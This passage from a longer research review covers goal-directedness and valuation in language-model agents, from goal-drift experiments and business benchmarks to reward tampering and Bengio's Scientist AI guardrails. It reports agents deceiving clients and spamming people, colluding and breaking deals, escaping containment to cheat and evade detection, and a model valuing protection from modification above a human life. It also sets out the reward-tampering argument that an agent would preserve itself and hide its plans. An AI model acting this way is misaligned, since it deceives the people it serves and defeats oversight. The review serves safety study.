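where R_actual is the agent's average score, R_random is the average score for acting at random, and R_able is what the agent would score if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by doing its best.

In one task, the model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate R_able, the researchers first asked the model only for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made the same errors on every block and chose the two that seemed tallest. If this simulated agent's towers averaged 17 cm, random ones 15 cm and the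 model's own 16.5 cm, the model's GD would be 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

In other tasks, the model divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by only describing the arrangement or by building it. While the model was building, random actions replaced a fifth of its own, and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it.

Most of the eight models, which date from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so. Measuring each block four times would have halved the typical error. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given design, but did no better than the other models when it also had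 to choose the design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, which represents full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in mostly the same order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not close the gap.

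The measure assumes that a model performs at its full ability on the short tasks used to estimate that ability. It also cannot distinguish a weak goal from a competing one. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained these models to finish quickly and keep their output short, so a model might stop measuring because of that training rather than because its goal is weak. Their experiments also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not hold for current agents.

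### A grid world with keys and doors

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the network. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floor to mazes with a single route between any two points. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, let the model attempt each grid ten times, and found the shortest paths with a standard search algorithm.

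The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the positions of the goal and the obstacles rather than to the look of particular layouts.

The researchers then added keys:

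| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two shortest paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model always fetched the key when it needed one, as we would expect of an agent that can pursue a subgoal to reach its main goal. But it also picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards that key, though some of them would have done so by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. The useless key rarely stopped the model from reaching the goal.

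### Coarse maps and short plans

To find out what the model encoded about the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from its coordinates and the network's activations. On activations from before the model wrote its reasoning, a small neural-network probe was right about 70% of the time, and a linear probe did much worse. The resulting maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but showed walls poorly.

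A wrong move on the real grid might be sensible on a blurred map, so the researchers computed the shortest paths on each map they had recovered. About 58% of the model's mistakes were correct moves on these maps, so many of its failures may come from inaccurate beliefs rather than from not pursuing the goal. Across all moves, however, the maps fit the model's behavior slightly less well than the real grid did, with 83% of moves correct on the maps and 87% on the grid. The maps fit better than the grid when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

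Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the reasoning, it got the first move right 42% of the time and all of the first five right 7% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66%, but it predicted long sequences less well, and the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. The network apparently shifted from encoding the surroundings to encoding its next step.

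It is less certain that the model used these maps and plans. Changing the activations at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had read them, did not affect its moves. Only changes across all layers at once affected them, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. The evidence that the representation guides behaviour is therefore weaker here than for Othello-GPT.

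### Keeping a goal under pressure

A grid task takes a few dozen moves, but people want agents to work for days. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They prompted each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. Each step covered one quarter. The agent then received emails from clients and news about competitors that gave reasons to pursue the other goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it.

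Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models. They calculate goal drift at step t as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total,

where B_goal is the amount invested in stocks that suit the agent's goal, B_other is the amount in the other stocks, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with $60 million in the right stocks, $20 million in the wrong ones and $20 million uninvested has a score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. If the agent invests everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. Uninvested money counts half, so an agent that buys nothing gets 0.5 even if it is only being cautious. The score depends on what the agent holds now, so an agent can return to zero by correcting its portfolio. Arike and colleagues instead added up investments over the whole test and compared them with a run without pressure.

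Arike and colleagues found goal drift in all four of the 2024 models they tested. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on the earlier measure. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The agents did worse when they had to return to a goal they had set aside. In this version, the prompt told them to pursue profits until the fund reached a target and then go back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already had. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

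Arike and colleagues tested whether agents lose track of a goal when it is far back in the prompt. Replacing the history with one token repeated thousands of times caused little drift from the goal. But when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

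The explanation also weakens the evidence from agents that keep to their goals. An agent that bought profitable stocks in the first quarter can keep to its goal for another 29 quarters by buying profitable stocks again. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The models with almost no drift included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

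The researchers then had each model take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In the hardest version, GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and ten more after it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 then reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. The other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

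Copying the past can also make an agent too persistent. When the researchers changed the goal in the prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old one. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

An agent that takes over a task may have a good reason to follow its predecessor. If the user has apparently accepted 30 quarters of green investment, perhaps the user wants it. Some of this behaviour may therefore come from misunderstanding the goal rather than losing it. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that it had to reinvest its existing stocks as well as new money. Results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. Still, a harness that passes a long task from one model to another should probably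 check the record of a poor start before passing it on in full.

### Running a business

The longest tests of whether agents keep a goal involve running a business. Petersson (2025) reports in *Vending-Bench*, the original vending-machine simulation, that every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

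In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On a leaderboard from before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of decline.

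That is good evidence that an agent can pursue one goal through a very long task. Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that, but the difference may reflect its business skill rather than its commitment to profit. Nobody has applied Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability to this test. GPT-5.6 Sol also seemed to keep pursuing profit in a version where agents compete. It proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

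Agents have done worse with real businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 sent spam to job seekers. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

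In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three current models each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Astra may have correctly expected to lose money on anything it tried in 77 hours, in which case doing little was the best way to pursue profit. It may also have given up, or been unwilling to take risks with someone else's money. The accounts alone don't show which explanation is right, and the same is true of the sleeping agents.

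### Fitting a utility function to choices

Each agent described so far had a goal that someone wrote down. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had specified. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly to estimate the probability of each choice.

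They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting procedure looks for the values of μ and σ that best match the choices. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. Researchers can leave the last comparison out of the fit and check whether the prediction is right.

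No set of utilities would fit a model's preferences well if they were inconsistent, for instance if the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones. They conclude that language models develop value systems of their own, and report cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

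*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit with seven newer models and predicted 94% of the held-out choices. But it also found a gap between a model's utilities and its behaviour. Choosing an outcome in a questionnaire takes no effort, so a model that chooses one may not work any harder to bring it about.

A model could also answer many of these questions consistently by merely reporting the common view. Nearly all texts, for example, treat nuclear war as worse than losing $100. The fit shows that one ranking describes the answers well, but not whether the ranking is the model's own.

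### Preferences that change with the setting

Earlier researchers gave language models questionnaires designed for people and found that the answers often changed with the wording or the order of the options. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which scores for cultural values were highly unstable across formats and phrasings. Models' choices between pairs of outcomes are more robust. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated from such choices stayed consistent when the questions were rephrased or translated into seven languages.

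The task a model is doing affects its choices more than the wording of the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries on traits such as having "better vibes". Rewording the prompt significantly changed 10% of the comparisons, while changing the task changed 37%.

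The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely depended on the task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the finer trade-offs did. If outcome A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1, with "no change" set at zero, the exchange rate is two Bs for one A. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rates in any two settings typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

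Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. For example, a model writing a school essay may choose the option that makes a better essay. Either way, a safety test in one setting is a poor guide to the exact trade-offs a model will make in another.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model may contain several rankings. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. It will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Each ranking is consistent, but the model's overall choices form a cycle that a single utility function cannot represent.

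All these tests measure stated preferences. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, without pointing out the conflict. A language model scores the agent's actions for each value, using criteria that psychologists have checked. The researchers also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and GPT-5.4 showed clearly different values in the two forms. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the multiple-choice test counts answers while the agent test relies on a language model's scores.

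Changing the harness also changed the results. GPT-5.4 scored 4.1 for discomfort with ambiguity in a basic agent loop and 8.5 in the Codex harness. Codex made GPT-5.4 appear less closed-minded but Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded, so a harness does not shift every model in the same direction. The researchers also tried to make GPT-5.4 rank five moral values in an order very different from its own. With an instruction in the basic loop, it put none of the five in the intended place, but with a skill (a set of instructions built into the harness) in Codex, it put all five there.

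### What it means for a model to have a goal

How to interpret these results depends on what counts as a goal. On one view, a goal is an internal state that helps to cause behaviour. Arghal and colleagues favour looking for such states, because an agent with a hidden goal could behave well during a test, and one with the right goal could fail through a false belief. They draw on the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposes interpreting what happens inside a network in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. But they used their probes to find where the agent represented the goal square to be, and an agent trying to avoid that square would also need to encode its location. To identify a goal in this sense, researchers would have to find a state that makes the agent seek the square and show that changing that state redirects the agent.

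Arike and colleagues instead adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. On this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps us predict the system's behaviour, regardless of how the system works inside. MacDermott and colleagues, whose work Arghal and colleagues cite, turned this into a measure based on how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra has the goal of making money in Vending-Bench 2. The approach is less helpful when several descriptions fit the behaviour equally well. An agent that buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones could have a mixed goal, or it could be pursuing the right goal badly.

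A third possibility is that the goal belongs to a character the model is playing, a view associated with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 begins by telling the model it is Charles Paxton, an agent that manages a vending machine business. On this account, Paxton wants profits, and the network produces what Paxton would do next. This explains inherited drift, because a history of green investments suggests a character who cares about emissions. It also explains why preferences change between a school essay and a video script.

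A goal can have real effects even if the agent is only playing a role. For example, an agent playing a ruthless administrator can delete a real thesis. A role can also be stable, because developers can train a model to return to the same character. Such training may explain why GPT-5.1 recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift.

The first and third views predict different results when the role changes. A preference should survive the change if it is a lasting state of the network and disappear if it belongs to the character. Trhlik and colleagues varied the task rather than the character, but their results fit a mixture of the two views. The broad ranking stays the same, while the exchange rates depend on what the model is writing.

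## What an explicit valuation layer adds and what it risks

A language model may make one trade-off in a school essay and another in a video script, so a developer might prefer to keep the trade-offs in a separate valuation layer. The layer can assign the same value, such as −400, to the loss of a user's only copy of a file, whatever the agent is writing. Developers can read that number and change it without retraining the language model. They can also use the layer's scores to detect that a long task is going wrong before it ends.

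How much a developer gains from an explicit valuation layer depends on the scorer. If the scorer is a language model, its scores may also shift with the setting. Developers can query a scorer that is a trained network, but they can't read its priorities from a list.

### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form grades only the finished solution, so a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it learns anything from them. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps of reasoning could learn from the mistake straight away, as a chess player can after losing a piece.

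Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function and that emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

Sutskever didn't name the man, but the story resembles that of "Elliot", a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a bad venture and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents. Damasio and his colleagues later asked patients with similar damage to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional large penalties led to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and produced a net gain of $250 over ten. Healthy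 players learned to avoid the first two decks, but the patients kept choosing them. An agent might similarly keep deleting folders because most deletions go well.

These cases suggest that knowledge and reasoning are not enough for good decisions. They are weaker evidence about emotion, because damage to the front of the brain can impair other abilities too. They also don't show that an AI needs a separate scorer. When Patel asked whether pretraining might supply a value function implicitly, Sutskever agreed that it could. He expects value functions to make learning more efficient, but added that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. He thinks a more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

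### Critics, step scorers, action values and constraints

A *critic* is a network that learns a value function V(s). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the estimated chance of success from state s. A *process reward model* scores whether each step of written reasoning is sound. Their scores can differ because a correct line of algebra may not help solve the problem. An *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in state s, so an agent can use it to rank possible actions before choosing one.

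A constraint blocks an action instead of ranking it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before installation, a deployment layer compares the patch's predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds.

The difference would matter if free space in the disk-space example became a hundred times as valuable. Deleting the folder would then score 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 400 = 930, and archiving it would score 0.9 × 800 = 720, so an agent that ranks its options would delete it. A rule against any action with more than a 1% chance of destroying an only copy would still prevent the deletion.

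Developers mostly use critics during training and usually discard them afterwards. The finished agent's weights still reflect the critic's scores, but the agent has no separate valuation layer. Comparisons of training with and without a critic therefore show whether scoring helps an agent learn, but provide less evidence about whether the agent should keep a critic after training.

### How a critic assigns credit

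Suppose an agent has five steps in which to free disk space without losing any files. It succeeds in one run and fails in another, and the only reward comes at the end. The critic's estimate starts at 0.5 in both runs. The credit for each step is the change in that estimate, which is the temporal difference error from Sutton's design with γ = 1.

| Step | Successful run | Estimate | Credit | Failed run | Estimate | Credit |
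|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the largest folder | 0.6 | +0.1 | Find the largest folder | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Check for other copies | 0.7 | +0.1 | Check for other copies | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3 | Copy it to a second disk | 0.9 | +0.2 | Copy it to a temporary folder | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | Delete the original | 0.9 | 0 | Delete the original | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | Restart the machine | 1 | +0.1 | Restart, which empties the temporary folder | 0 | −0.1 |

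The credits add up to +0.5 for the successful run and −0.5 for the failed one. In the failed run, most of the blame goes to step 3, two steps before the files disappear, while the sensible check in step 2 still gets positive credit.

Without a critic, the simplest method compares each run's result with the group average. Every step, including the check, gets +0.5 in the successful run and −0.5 in the failed one. Over many runs, the rewards and penalties for the check would cancel out, so the agent could still learn that step 3 makes the difference, but "more slowly", as Sutskever puts it.

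A critic can also mislead. If it wrongly rated the temporary folder as highly as the second disk, step 3 would get +0.2, and the deletion and the restart would be blamed instead.

### Training without a critic, and bringing it back

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its 2025 reasoning model R1, with GRPO, which uses group comparisons instead of a critic. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training a critic alongside the model takes twice as much time and memory, but without one, intermediate steps get no credit of their own. Patel recalled that the DeepSeek-R1 paper gave another reason for omitting a critic, that a model can take so many paths that it is hard to learn which ones lead to success. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

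Critics had trouble with long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces much of this trouble to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained for a different task. The remedy, which *VAPO* (2025) also uses, is to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions are accurate, and only then train the language model.

Both papers also change how the final result affects learning at earlier tokens. PPO, the standard algorithm that uses a critic, shrinks the influence of later prediction errors by a factor λ for each token in between. With λ at 0.95, an error 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its full weight. Both papers set λ to 1 when training the critic, so the result counts in full however long the answer is, though the earlier paper keeps λ at 0.95 for the language model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic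 write out its reasoning before it gives a number.

Results on agent tasks favour giving each step its own credit. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld's household tasks. The figures for prompting and for GRPO at 7 billion parameters come from *SAPO* (2026). The other results at 1.5 billion come from *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the last two results in the table come from *VETTA* (2026).

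| Method | Parameters | Learned critic | Credit for each step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only (ReAct) | 1.5 billion | No | No | 12.8% |
| GRPO | 1.5 billion | No | No | 75.8% |
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | No | Yes | 85.5% |
| ProGPO | 1.5 billion | No | Yes | 90.1% |
| GRPO | 7 billion | No | No | 77.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 7 billion | Yes | Yes | 94.3% |
| VETTA | 7 billion | Yes | Yes | 95.5% |

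The results come from separate experiments, so small differences between papers mean little. But the critics' advantage over GRPO is large, and it also appears within a single paper. On ScienceWorld's science tasks, *VETTA* reports 38.1% for GRPO, 50.7% for Turn-PPO and 52.2% for its own method.

But GiGPO and ProGPO recover much of the same advantage without a critic. GiGPO finds states that occur in several runs and compares the agent's next actions. *GAGPO* (2026) averages the later results across states with exactly matching text, which amounts to a lookup table of values. *RELACE* (2026) estimates each action's credit in hindsight, with no separate value or reward model.

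Exact matching works because ALFWorld and WebShop always describe the same state in the same words. A company server's output rarely repeats exactly, because it includes timestamps and process numbers. A learned critic can treat two such outputs as describing much the same situation, so its advantage over exact matching may be bigger in ordinary work than in these tests.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that training without a critic still involves values. To update the weights, an algorithm such as GRPO passes a signal backwards through the network, and this signal resembles information about how earlier choices affect later reward. The proof assumes that small changes in an action produce smooth changes in what follows, but a language model chooses discrete tokens, and a single character can change which folder a command deletes. Still, the paper offers one explanation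 of why GRPO works as well as it does on long tasks.

### Exploiting the scorer

An agent that searches for high scores will find the scorer's mistakes as well as good plans. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the scorer's rating of each has a typical random error of 1 point. The highest-rated plan will on average look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the overestimate rises to about 3.9 points. A more thorough search can therefore make an agent more confident in a plan that is no better.

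In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits a loophole in its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) compares this to a corporation finding legal ways to avoid tax. In the paper's extreme example, an AI with the goal of reducing deadly disease could achieve it by eliminating all life. Learned scorers are especially vulnerable to reward hacking because their mistakes are hard to list in advance. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gave reward hacking as one reason for not using a process reward model.

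Bengio and his co-authors worry more about *reward tampering*, in which an agent seizes control of whatever issues the reward. An AI's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and a capable agent might be able to reach that computer, just as a bear that did tricks for fish as a cub can, once grown, take the fish from its trainer. They argue that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward is to overwrite those numbers and then stop people from undoing the change. Such an agent would have reason to preserve itself and to hide its plan until it was strong enough to carry it out.

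This argument assumes that the agent pursues reward itself. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the agent may learn to pursue something else. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, so it had learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward.

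An agent that plans with an explicit cost function has less reason to tamper with it if the agent judges every predicted future by its current cost function, because rewriting the function would not in itself improve a future's score. The agent would still seek states that its current function wrongly scores as good.

Leaving out the valuation layer doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Current language-model agents generally have no explicit cost function that could explain this behavior. With a readable one, developers could at least check what they had told the agent to value.

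### Are fixed costs enough for control?

LeCun would hard-wire the intrinsic cost so that learning cannot change it. This has an advantage over fine-tuning a language model to behave well, because his planner would apply the cost to every plan and no user could make it skip that step.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the cost function. Some of LeCun's suggestions would work against human control. For example, a robot penalised for a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. LeCun also suggests rewarding the sight of human joy, but says little about how to compute that reward.

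Byrnes therefore works out one possible version. People rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and developers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The agent might then find that people on a permanent morphine drip score very well, or that a film with certain odd textures scores better than any real person. Freezing the network prevents drift but also preserves its mistakes. LeCun's planner could be very good at finding those mistakes, because it adjusts its actions in whatever direction lowers the cost, and researchers use much the same method to make images that fool a classifier.

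The critic adds a second weakness because it learns from the agent's past experience and has little basis for evaluating a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Among many such plans, the planner will tend to choose those the critic overrates.

Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind. If the cost module read the world model's representation of a scene instead of raw video, the film might not fool it. But the world model keeps learning, so the numbers that once represented a happy person could come to represent something else, and a fixed cost module would not adjust. A fixed drive can go wrong even without such a change, as in Sutskever's example of hunger, which served our ancestors well but misleads people who have plenty of food.

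This matters more for an agent that can invent technology or influence people, because it has many more ways to exploit its cost function than a robot arm choosing its next small movement. Experiments have hardly tested the dispute, since V-JEPA 2-AC had no intrinsic cost. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because something in most people's brains makes them care about others, but he wants it found before anyone builds the rest of the system.

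### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would keep the world model and leave out the goals. He and his colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. One part generates explanations of observations, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions.

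Such a system must learn from text without imitating the people who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a sentence such as "this folder is backed up" as a claim that a particular source made. The Predictor separately assigns a probability that the folder is backed up. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers.

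The Predictor could then check the actions of other agents. A guardrail would withhold permission if an action raised the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α:

log [P(H | act) / (1 − P(H | act))] − log [P(H | abstain) / (1 − P(H | abstain))] > α,

where H is the harm. Suppose deleting a folder brings a 5% chance of losing the only copy of something, and leaving it alone brings a 0.1% chance. Deleting multiplies the odds of loss by about 53, so the left-hand side is about 4. People would choose α and decide which harms to check. Scientist AI therefore has a kind of valuation layer too, but it lies outside the Predictor, in code that people can audit.

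The 2026 paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the effects of those answers. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, hazards not evident in the data, or agents that people build around the Predictor.

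Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to develop the idea, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

### Objections to a system without goals

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the problem of dangerous advice. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer, it might truthfully describe a plan that includes building an agent. A guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if it detected the danger.

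The same critique goes too far in arguing that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. Records of other people's experiments contain causal information, and someone who only reads about a medical trial can still learn from it. The objection has more force for questions that nobody has tested. Scientist AI could propose an experiment, but a person or an agent would have to run it.

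Most developers want agents, and Bengio now plans to offer one. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said the agent could choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes a modified training method would give this agent similar guarantees.

An explicit valuation layer would also bring back the problem of agents searching for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions and an agent can submit 100 versions of a harmful plan. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through. A harness could limit the number of attempts, and Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

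A Predictor as capable as the best agents would cost billions of dollars to train from scratch, and critics whom Wiblin mentions fear that it would arrive too late to matter. Bengio's nearer-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail. This is much cheaper but gives weaker assurances, because the existing model has already learned to imitate people.

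## Whether text, tools and feedback give enough grounding

A guardrail that estimates the chance of losing the only copy of a folder is useful only if its estimate is about the actual folder. The guardrail and the agent it checks both receive the folder's name as text, and critics have long argued that text alone cannot connect a system to the things the text describes. If they are right, a guardrail that works only from text has the same weakness as the agent.

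### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain how Harnad applied this to AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

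1. A symbolic AI program has access only to symbols and to rules for manipulating them by their shapes.
2. Such rules do not determine what any symbol picks out in the world.
3. The symbols therefore have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

Harnad criticized programs like SHRDLU, which followed typed instructions to move blocks in a simulated world. Its programmer had decided by hand which property of the blocks "red" stood for. Harnad thought symbols could be grounded by combining them with neural networks that link them to perception.

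A language model is a neural network that represents words as lists of numbers (vectors) rather than as arbitrary symbols. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But these similarities come from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think a version of Harnad's problem remains.

Bender and Koller made the best-known argument about language models in 2020, with a thought experiment that van Duijn and colleagues recount. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help in fending off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer. The argument behind the story is:

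1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention.
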